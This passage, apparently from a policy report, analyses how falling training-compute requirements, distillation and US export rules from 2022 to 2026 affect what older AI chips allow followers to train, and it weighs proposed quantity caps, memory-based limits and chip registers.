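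The higher figure depends heavily on a single score, for which the computing needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. According to MIRI's full post, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, after an unusually large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the computing or less. That difference reflects the two companies' different methods rather than a week of progress.

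Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the 2025 paper, objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. MIRI's author repeated the analysis without those two, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his objection was wrong as stated. He still considers the estimate too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests and to use long reasoning at inference, but he also thinks 3 is too low for catch-up. MIRI's author forecast that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall twentyfold in a year, and Shah forecast a fall of about thirteenfold.

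Much of the gap between 3 and 16 comes from what the estimates include. MIRI's estimate includes gains from post-training and from models that learned from stronger ones. Ho and colleagues leave models that learned from stronger ones out of their main estimate. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a chip control, because the control has to hold against followers who already know that something is possible and often how to do it. Epoch AI's article, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, gives a guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. An assessor could reasonably use 6 to 10 as a central estimate and treat 3 as the optimistic case.

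### What four years of progress do to a GPT-4-sized run

If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run that once took C FLOP takes C ÷ r^t after t years. The table applies this to GPT-4's run over four years, using the earlier figures for an A100's yearly output and rental price.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after four years | A100-years | A100s for a ninety-day run | Rent |
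|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 21,600 | $64 million |
| 3× | 2.6 × 10²³ | 66 | 270 | $800,000 |
| 6× | 1.6 × 10²² | 4.1 | 17 | $50,000 |
| 16× | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.08 | 1, for a month | $1,000 |
| 60× | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0004 | 1, for under four hours | $5 |

The last row is absurd because it implies that someone could match GPT-4 with half the computing needed to train the image-recognition network ResNet-50. A rate of 60 may describe how quickly others catch up with a new and inefficient model, but it cannot last for four years at the same level of ability. The row for 16 is hard to believe for the same reason.

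MIRI's data also show that the computing needed to score just below GPT-4 fell about 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or 150-fold in total. That leaves about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 35 A100-years. Some of the newer models make up for a smaller training run by reasoning for longer when they answer, so part of the computing has moved to inference, where older chips are less of a handicap. The figure also covers only the final training run.

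The same formula gives the delay that a shortage of chips causes. A developer who can perform only B FLOP has to wait ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r) years from the date of the original run. Having a tenth of the necessary computing means a wait of 2.1 years at a rate of 3, 1.3 years at 6, and about nine months at 20. At a rate of 3, a developer with a hundred A100s and a year to use them could match GPT-4 with methods available 3.6 years after the original run. At a rate of 6, methods available after 2.2 years would be enough. For a Grok 4-sized run, the corresponding delays are 6.5 and 4.0 years.

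### Whether small operators get the full benefit

These calculations apply the same saving in computing to training runs of every size, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the saving appears only in large runs.

Most language models now use a design called the Transformer, which dates from 2017 and replaced an older one, the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the method for telling the model the order of the words. They measured how much more computing each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Including estimates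 from other papers for better data and other untested changes brought the total for small models to about 76, compared with the gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023 reported in the 2024 paper.

To explain the difference, the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for notable models of 2023, gives a reduction of about 350-fold. Chinchilla scaling, which increases the amount of text in step with the size of the model, also matters more in large runs. Earlier advice had favoured larger models. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold reduction that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

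This result depends on extrapolating from measurements of tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. There was also little published guidance on how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023 and does not test post-training or better data.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones, but a laboratory with a few dozen old chips already works at the scale where the gains are large. They estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single A100 completes in 80 seconds. The reconstructed gain is in the thousands for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which thirteen A100s complete in about ninety days.

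The relevant saving for a follower is the one at the scale of the model it wants to match. If savings grow with scale, the computing needed to reach GPT-4's level falls faster than the computing needed for a weak chatbot. Scale dependence would therefore hinder someone repeating a large run on old chips much less than someone building tiny models.

The study gives a better reason for comfort, which is that the largest savings can happen only once. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so nobody trying to match it can save computing by switching from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this matters with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. A rate measured from 2012 may therefore overstate future savings.

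MIRI's figures, however, begin in 2023, long after the switch to Transformers, and still show a rapid fall. The most likely explanation is better training data. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. The money and skill needed to make such data are a barrier that has little to do with chips, though anyone can copy a good dataset once its owner publishes it.

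A shortage of chips may also make it harder to discover better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest advances needed a great deal of computing to develop and test. A developer with few chips would then depend on what others discover. So far that has been enough, since the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling both appeared in published papers. If leading companies keep the next such advance secret, followers could wait much longer for it.

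### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling costs help leading developers as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets.

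In their model, hardware determines how much computing a given sum buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that computing produces. A chip control can stop its target from getting better hardware, but algorithms keep improving. Suppose the developer with a hundred A100s never gets another chip while the largest runs grow fivefold a year. After four years those runs are 625 times as large, so the control has achieved its relative aim of leaving the developer further behind. But it has failed at the absolute aim of keeping the developer below GPT-4's level, which the hundred A100s can by then match even if the computing needed for a given capability falls by only a factor of three a year.

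Some researchers conclude that governing the frontier is enough. If the largest developers build a dangerous capability first, they can also detect it first, warn others and prepare. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an advanced model that finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments can use the time before weaker models catch up to tighten checks on other things an attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA. Aarne and Petrie also base their case for governing the frontier on the largest developers' lead, and add that the most powerful models are the most likely source of serious risk.

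Pilz and colleagues are more guarded, claiming only that oversight of the largest developers helps "at least for a time". The danger later spreads beyond them, and a better model does not always provide a defence. They point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks in any field where models approach the best possible performance, because followers keep improving after the leaders have stopped.

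Leading developers also probably do not always find dangerous capabilities first. They have to test for them, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some may be discovered only after release. Specialised models may not come from the largest developers, in which case tracking the most advanced general models would give no warning of the danger. Pilz and colleagues put the protein-structure model AlphaFold at about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one A100 could complete in about nine days.

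The case for governing only the frontier therefore depends on how much warning defenders get. If a follower had to train its own model on a small stock of old chips, defenders would have between two and seven years, by the delays calculated above. But the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by only months. For general models, published weights will usually end the warning period long before the fall in training compute does. That fall matters more when nobody publishes the weights of a model with the capability in question.

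### The argument that weak models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that leaders will eventually lose most of their advantage. They start from a formula for a model's average error when it predicts text:

error = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training computation. The 1.7 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computing cuts the rest of the error by 30%, so each further tenfold increase removes less error than the last.

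The paper compares a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on each model, with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader's effective computing therefore grows fourteenfold a year and the meek developer's fourfold. If both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap between their errors peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, according to the formula. It shrinks to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty, although the leader is by then spending vastly more.

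A control on newer chips would take away the meek developer's hardware improvements. Without them, the gap peaks higher, at 0.28 after 3.8 years, and is still 0.16 after ten years. In this model, even a complete freeze on hardware only delays convergence. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson therefore doubt that limits on total computing can keep frontier abilities from becoming widespread. They call the years when the gap is wide a "governance window" in which rules can still target a few large developers.

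All this assumes that models keep learning to predict a fixed body of human text, so that everyone approaches the same limit. Developers now also use reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that human text does not contain. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their result holds in that case. A small difference in average error can also correspond to a large difference in ability, since skills such as arithmetic affect few of the words in a typical text. In direct competition, such as between an attacker and a defender, a slight advantage may decide the outcome.

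They call their data inconclusive. The gap in test scores between cheap commercial models and the best available ones had closed quickly, but the gap between small open models and the best had stayed the same or grown. An assessor should not count on the leaders' advantage disappearing, though a control meant to deny rivals a particular capability can fail even if that advantage lasts.

### Distillation

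In distillation, a follower trains a "student" model on the outputs of a leader's stronger "teacher" model. The outputs may be written answers, which any paying user can collect, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. The student learns more from the probabilities, but a company that offers its model only as an online service can withhold them.

The savings can be large. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training computation. If a run of GPT-4's size could shrink by the same proportion, it would take about 160 A100-years instead of 5,300. This is only an illustration, because BERT was a far smaller and simpler model than GPT-4.

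Such figures normally count only the computing used to train the student, not the teacher, so part of the apparent improvement in efficiency is computing that someone else has already done. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out models they know to be distilled, though developers often do not say whether they used distillation. MIRI's author defends including them, arguing that followers will use existing models when they can. That assumption is better for a follower with access to a strong teacher, but it makes catching up look too easy for one without access. Leading companies can sometimes withdraw access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude.

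Distillation is well suited to older chips because the follower's chips only have to train the smaller student model, while the teacher model can keep running on its owner's newest hardware. Limiting the follower's chips does not stop it from collecting the teacher's answers, and the student's training run may be small enough for A100s. Distillation can therefore shorten the lag considerably, although Epoch AI notes that it does not explain all of the progress Chinese developers have made in catching up with American ones.

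Distillation also makes followers depend on the leader. Epoch AI points out that if the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation lets others reproduce that model's abilities with less computing but does not give them access to higher ones. Someone has to train a better teacher model first. If a leading company uses its strongest model only internally, followers who rely on distillation have no public answers to learn from and have to wait until the model is released, leaked or stolen.

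## Learning from the lines the United States has drawn since 2022

Past controls offer another way to judge older chips, because the United States has changed which chips it restricts several times since 2022, and companies have responded each time. The effects of these changes are hard to isolate because Chinese developers also stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips. The quality of a Chinese model therefore does not prove whether a particular restriction worked.

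### From a fixed lag to the largest possible lead

For decades American officials tried to keep China a set number of chip generations behind. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, described the usual aim as a gap of at least two generations in chipmaking technology. It also found that China, which had been seven to ten years behind in 1986, was by then two years behind or less.

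A policy that keeps a rival a set number of chip generations behind lets American companies keep exporting products that are no longer cutting-edge at home. But the rival eventually gets every chip, so the policy can only delay a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability. The length of the delay also depends on how often new generations come out. IFP notes that Nvidia used to release one every two or three years, so a two-generation lag meant four to six years. At the current yearly pace, it means about two.

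In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected what he called a "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as fundamental as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips.

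Under the old practice, a chip became acceptable to sell once enough better ones existed. Sullivan's doctrine made a chip's age irrelevant, since any chip that added much to China's total computing power would narrow the US lead. The 2022 threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, fitted this doctrine because it stayed fixed as newer chips improved. At first it covered only Nvidia's two latest generations of data-centre chips. By late 2026 it still covered the A100, which was then three generations behind the newest.

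### Performance density and the chips below the line

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bits among them. The 2022 rule also had an interconnect condition, which Nvidia avoided with the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced that condition with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Exporters needed a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. They had to notify the government before exporting weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, and officials could then demand a licence.

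The density test covers small chips. Without it, a designer could replace one large die with three small ones, each with a TPP of 1,700, and the buyer could connect them. Small modern dies exceed the density limit because their performance is high for their area. A designer can stay under the limit by spreading modest performance over a large die, but then the buyer pays for silicon that does little arithmetic.

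The densities below are calculated from published die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 | Not covered |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | Not covered |
| H100 and H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Licence needed |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Licence needed |

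The rule therefore covered the A100, then three years old, but not the V100, which IFP confirms needs no licence. The V100 is slow, and its older manufacturing process also gives it a low density. Excluding it is sensible if the aim is to hold back frontier training, since a run of Grok 4's size would take about 1.3 million V100s for ninety days. But the rule does nothing to hold back biological design models, since about 63 V100s could complete a run of 10²³ FLOP in a year.

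The rule also covered gaming cards that were fast enough. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D.

Demand for the restricted chips also moved abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the leading importers of advanced American chips. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention foreign data centres that rent out computing time. A Chinese company that could not buy an A100 could apparently rent something much better in Malaysia. So the Chinese models of 2024 to 2026 are poor evidence of what can be done with chips below the line, unless the developer has named its hardware.

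### The H20 and a limit that counted only arithmetic

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 rule. It uses the same large die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, which gives it a low density and a TPP 32 points below the notification threshold. Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Three months later officials promised to grant the licences, and in return Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chips in China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* also describes this arrangement. According to IFP, Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

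This episode is good evidence that a limit on arithmetic pushes designers towards memory. For a government worried about military use of finished models, the rule restricted the wrong property. The United States was also slow to respond. The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year before the rule changed, and Nvidia sold about 240,000 of them. The H20 needed no licence for about eighteen months after the 2023 rule, and Nvidia sold about 1.5 million. The later restrictions stopped new sales, but buyers kept the chips they already had.

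It is harder to tell how much the H20s helped China. Tencent said it used them for one large model, but the H20 is best at running finished models, and companies rarely disclose which chips they use for that.

### Selling the previous generation again

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now review each application on its merits instead of presuming it should refuse.

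The easier review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. The B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Unlike the 2023 rule, this one also limits memory bandwidth.

Whether a reduced Blackwell chip exceeds the TPP limit can depend on the number format. The B30A would have had about half the B300's speed, or 2,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 20,000, which is under the limit. At 4 bits it would have reached 7,500 trillion, for a TPP of 30,000, which is over it. The limit therefore excludes the B30A only because of its 4-bit speed, and most developers were not yet using 4-bit formats for training.

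Exporters must also meet conditions on quantity, testing and use:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States since it first went on sale there.
- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced type for American users.
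- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample from each batch. It may not have a financial stake in the sale.
- **Use.** The buyer may not be a military user and must screen anyone who gets remote access. A cloud company may not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

The preamble describes the volume limit as a share of units and the binding text describes it as a share of TPP, but these are equivalent for a single product. The starting date matters more, because the limit counts all American sales since launch, so Nvidia could send China more in one year than half of what it sold at home that year. The limit also rules out another chip like the H20 under this policy, because a chip with no American sales has a limit of zero.

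The government imposed the 25% fee through a separate import tariff in January 2026, not in the Federal Register text. The tariff applies because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing on the way to China. If Nvidia passed on the whole charge and it applied to the full price of the servers, an H200 cluster that cost 145 units in the earlier comparison would cost about 167, against 100 for an equally fast B300 cluster. That is a real penalty, but a government that wanted the computing power could pay it.

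The stated aim had changed too. BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That aim is still relative, but much weaker than Sullivan's.

### How much of the lead unrestricted sales would cost

IFP published its forecast a month before the January rule. The forecast used nine scenarios for unrestricted H200 sales to compare how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. The scenarios assume that Chinese buyers get 70% as much computing power per dollar from H200s as they would from Blackwells, and that Beijing adds subsidies of up to $15 billion.

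The range of 6.7 to 1.2 times mentioned earlier comes from the summary of IFP's report. The body of the report splits it in two according to the number format American companies use on Blackwell chips.

| Scenario for chips made in 2026 | US advantage if Blackwells run at 8 bits | US advantage if developers fully exploit 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
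| Unrestricted H200 sales | 4.0 to 1.3 times | 6.7 to 2.1 times |

One sentence in IFP's report gives the range of 4.0 to 1.3 for companies that use 4-bit arithmetic at scale. This must be a mistake, because the next sentence gives the higher range for that case, and 4-bit arithmetic favours the country with more Blackwells. The range in the summary covers both cases, but its lower end is 1.2 instead of the 1.3 given in the body.

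The jump from 21 to 49 also follows from IFP's assumption that 4-bit arithmetic can triple 70% of the new American computing power. That multiplies the total by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3, or 2.4, and 2.4 times 21 is about 50.

However, the table's two rows are not a fair comparison of policies, because the first assumes no smuggling, while the second assumes that China smuggles in some Blackwells as well as buying H200s. Part of the fall in the American advantage therefore comes from smuggling that might happen under either policy. IFP also did not model the rule that BIS adopted, which limits the number of chips. The forecast is most useful as a warning that a ban on the newest chips does not protect a large lead if sales of the previous generation are unlimited.

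### The dispute over the sales

The administration's case was mainly commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology companies and their suppliers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump giving jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers as his reasons.

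The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long made a fuller version of this argument. Chipmakers fund research from their sales, so losing Chinese customers leaves them less to spend on the next generation and frees Huawei from its strongest competitor in China. John Villasenor made a different argument in a January 2025 commentary for the Brookings Institution, that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to get more out of their chips.

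Opponents reply that Chinese factories cannot meet demand whatever the United States does. IFP expected China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1% to 2% of American production, so imported H200s would add to Huawei's chips instead of replacing them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia in total output. He also doubted that officials could enforce the January rule's conditions.

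This is a strong reply to the claim that sales would hold back Huawei's production, but it doesn't settle whether they would hold back its software. Engineers with plenty of Nvidia chips have less reason to fix the problems with Huawei's. IFP answers that DeepSeek already owned Nvidia chips when it tried to train on Ascends, and that better software would help Huawei little without more chips to run it on. Villasenor's point is correct but incomplete, because methods developed when chips are scarce also work on a larger cluster, so DeepSeek's efficiency does not make extra chips less valuable to it.

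Opponents also worry about American supply. H200s and Blackwells use the same type of memory and similar factory lines, and IFP points out that a wafer of Blackwells provides more computing power than a wafer of Hopper chips such as the H200. The January rule's supply condition addresses this objection, but BIS would find the certificate hard to check because it depends on what a factory would have made otherwise.

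### What China bought

Both sides of the dispute expected China to take large numbers of H200s if it could. IFP noted in December 2025 that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the chip. Beijing then withheld the approvals needed to import the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

Nvidia's accounts show much smaller sales. CBS News reports that licensed Hopper products brought in $2.4 billion from China, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, in the company's third quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $15 billion at that price, so either the reported number is too high or Nvidia had not counted most of them as sales in that quarter. To export 600,000 chips under the volume limit, Nvidia would also need to have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

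Even the smaller number matters for the absolute aim, because a single developer with 96,000 H200s could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in about a week and one of Grok 4's size in about five months. It matters less for the relative aim, since those chips together have about a fifth of the computing power of Huawei's planned 910C output for the year.

Nvidia gave no reason for ending these shipments in November, and it left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times notes that the company had just lost Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the strongest advocate of the sales, and was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. The US government had not withdrawn its approval, so the end of the sales is not evidence about the January rule.

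The episode weakens the argument that American companies needed the revenue. Nvidia's profits more than doubled in a year when China made up very little of its sales, although Chinese companies might have bought much more without Beijing's restrictions.

Beijing's reasons for refusing are less clear. Officials may think that domestic chips are good enough, or they may be accepting slower progress now to build up Huawei. The second explanation fits better with the signs that Chinese developers were using Blackwells at the same time. The large sales that IFP modelled never took place, so nobody has observed how they would affect the American lead.

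### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to rented chips on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones that share their work. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

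The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s. The table also converts 12 million TPP into numbers of other chips and shows what each group could train in ninety days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

| Chip | Number that reaches the threshold | Training in ninety days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
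| A100 | 2,400 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| H100 or H200 | 760 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 200 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold treats A100s and H200s almost equally but is somewhat stricter for the newest chips. The B300 group can train less because TPP counts 4-bit arithmetic, which 16-bit training does not use. V100s are below the performance limits that define the covered chips, so the rule does not apply to them.

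The threshold is low enough to obstruct frontier training. A group of H200s just below it would need more than fifty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But the same chips could train a biological design model as large as Evo 2 in ninety days, and in a year they would provide nearly three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, so it does not directly cap what one company can rent from several unconnected operators.

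The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. According to the National Law Review, an operator with chips already installed abroad may need permission before it starts supplying restricted customers above the threshold. This matters for older hardware, which may change customers several times before it wears out.

BIS added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. The BIS rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule would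 have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some closed models.

Lawyers question whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS also supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS now maintains that the October 2023 rule already barred such services.

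It is too early to measure what the rule has achieved. Data centres already supplying significant computing to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, ninety days from 19 November, to obtain a licence.

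## Choosing controls that reach beyond the newest chips

Several proposals go further than the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Some would restrict how much computing power a country can buy, some would track chips or clusters wherever they are, and others would protect AI models or prepare for their misuse.

### Limits on total quantity

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) therefore proposes that the US government limit both the quality and the quantity of chips exported to China. American companies could sell China any chip no better than those Chinese factories already make in commercially useful numbers, but the government would cap total sales to preserve a chosen lead in computing power. The paper estimates the current American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggests a target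 of about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the lead falls below 10 to 1.

Limiting exports to chips no better than China's own would block the H200, which is faster than Huawei's 910C, but allow a chip of the A100's class. The H20 would pass on speed but fail on memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes per second against about 3.2 for the 910C, so the rule has to specify which properties it compares. The limit would also rise as Chinese chips improve. If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, chips as fast as the H100 could qualify from late 2027. The 910C is also an awkward benchmark because using it would reward Huawei for getting around earlier controls to obtain dies from TSMC.

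The size of the cap matters more than what it is pegged to. Suppose the United States has 10.8 million H100-equivalents, or 72% of Epoch AI's world total, and China has a tenth as many. Letting the American lead fall to 8 to 1 would allow China another 270,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January 2026 rule could permit as many as 2 million H200 sales to China, although American customers would first have to buy 4 million, nearly as many as all the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold worldwide by October 2025. Even the smaller allowance would be too large if the aim is to keep China below a fixed level of capability, because 270,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 54 days. An allowance based on this ratio would also grow as the American stock grew.

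Nobody can measure the ratio precisely. Epoch AI's shares for the two countries imply a lead of about 7 to 1. Moolenaar's rule would stop all sales at that ratio but allow them at 12 to 1. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If these were all 910Cs, the two estimates would differ by about 470,000 H100-equivalents, more than the allowance in the example. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that a mistake would then affect a year of orders, and that the chips would stay in use long after the agencies corrected it.

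A quantity limit is the most direct way to preserve a lead in frontier models and automated AI research, because both depend on total computing power. It does little about dangers that require a few thousand chips or fewer. The main cost is lost sales. A peg would have excluded the H200s, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only about 2% of its revenue before they stopped.

### Counting memory as well as speed

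Regulators could close the gap that the H20 exposed if they also counted memory bandwidth or memory capacity. The US rule of January 2026 counts memory bandwidth for each chip.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that covers any connected group of AI chips with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. A cluster of H20s would exceed the speed limit at 107 chips but the memory limit at only 14. Clusters of 80-gigabyte A100s reach the memory limit with less than a third as many chips as the speed limit. Counting memory therefore makes the biggest difference for older and reduced-performance chips, which are slow for the amount of memory they have.

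A limit at this level would affect few ordinary users. Exceeding it would take about 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards on speed, or 27 of the rebuilt 48-gigabyte cards on memory. The limit is likely to become less effective over time, because developers are improving small models and storing weights in fewer bits, so the same amount of memory holds a better model each year.

### Registers of chips and their owners

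To enforce a limit on quantities or clusters, a government has to know who has the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international directory of chip owners. Monitoring would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or smaller. Whoever held the wafers or dies at each later stage would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would link every finished chip's serial number to an owner and record each resale or breakdown. Inspectors would check it by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

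A register would help enforce almost every other control in this section, though it forbids nothing by itself. The burden on large data centres would be moderate, since they already keep track of such expensive equipment. The register would fail to track chips that are never entered in it or that smugglers later move. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026 that would make companies verify that their AI chips remain in authorised places. A count that begins at the factory would miss chips sold years ago.

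### Shavit's scheme and the older chips

The directory is one part of Shavit's plan for verifying rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would record the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. The owner would keep a full account of every training run, and inspectors would check that the training it described had produced the recorded weights. Inspectors would need only one chip from an illegal run to expose it.

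Shavit acknowledges that many chips already on the market lack the security features the scheme needs, and that governments may be unable to modify or even find them. The scheme can't detect training runs small enough to be done entirely on these chips. Shavit expects them to matter less as newer chips become faster, and argues that the runs of greatest concern will probably be near the frontier.

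Controlling only the newest chips works against a danger that comes from having the most advanced models, but it fails against one that comes from reaching a fixed level of capability. One per cent of the A100s sold since 2022 is about 9,000 chips, which could complete 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than GPT-4's training run took. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the same chips could train more capable models every year until they wore out. After four years, they could produce in a year a model that would take 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, over five times the computing used to train Grok 4.

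Inspectors would also have to check far more of the monitored chips. For a 90% chance of catching an illegal run within thirty days of its end, Shavit's formula reduces to roughly

inspections per year = 885 × C × a ÷ H

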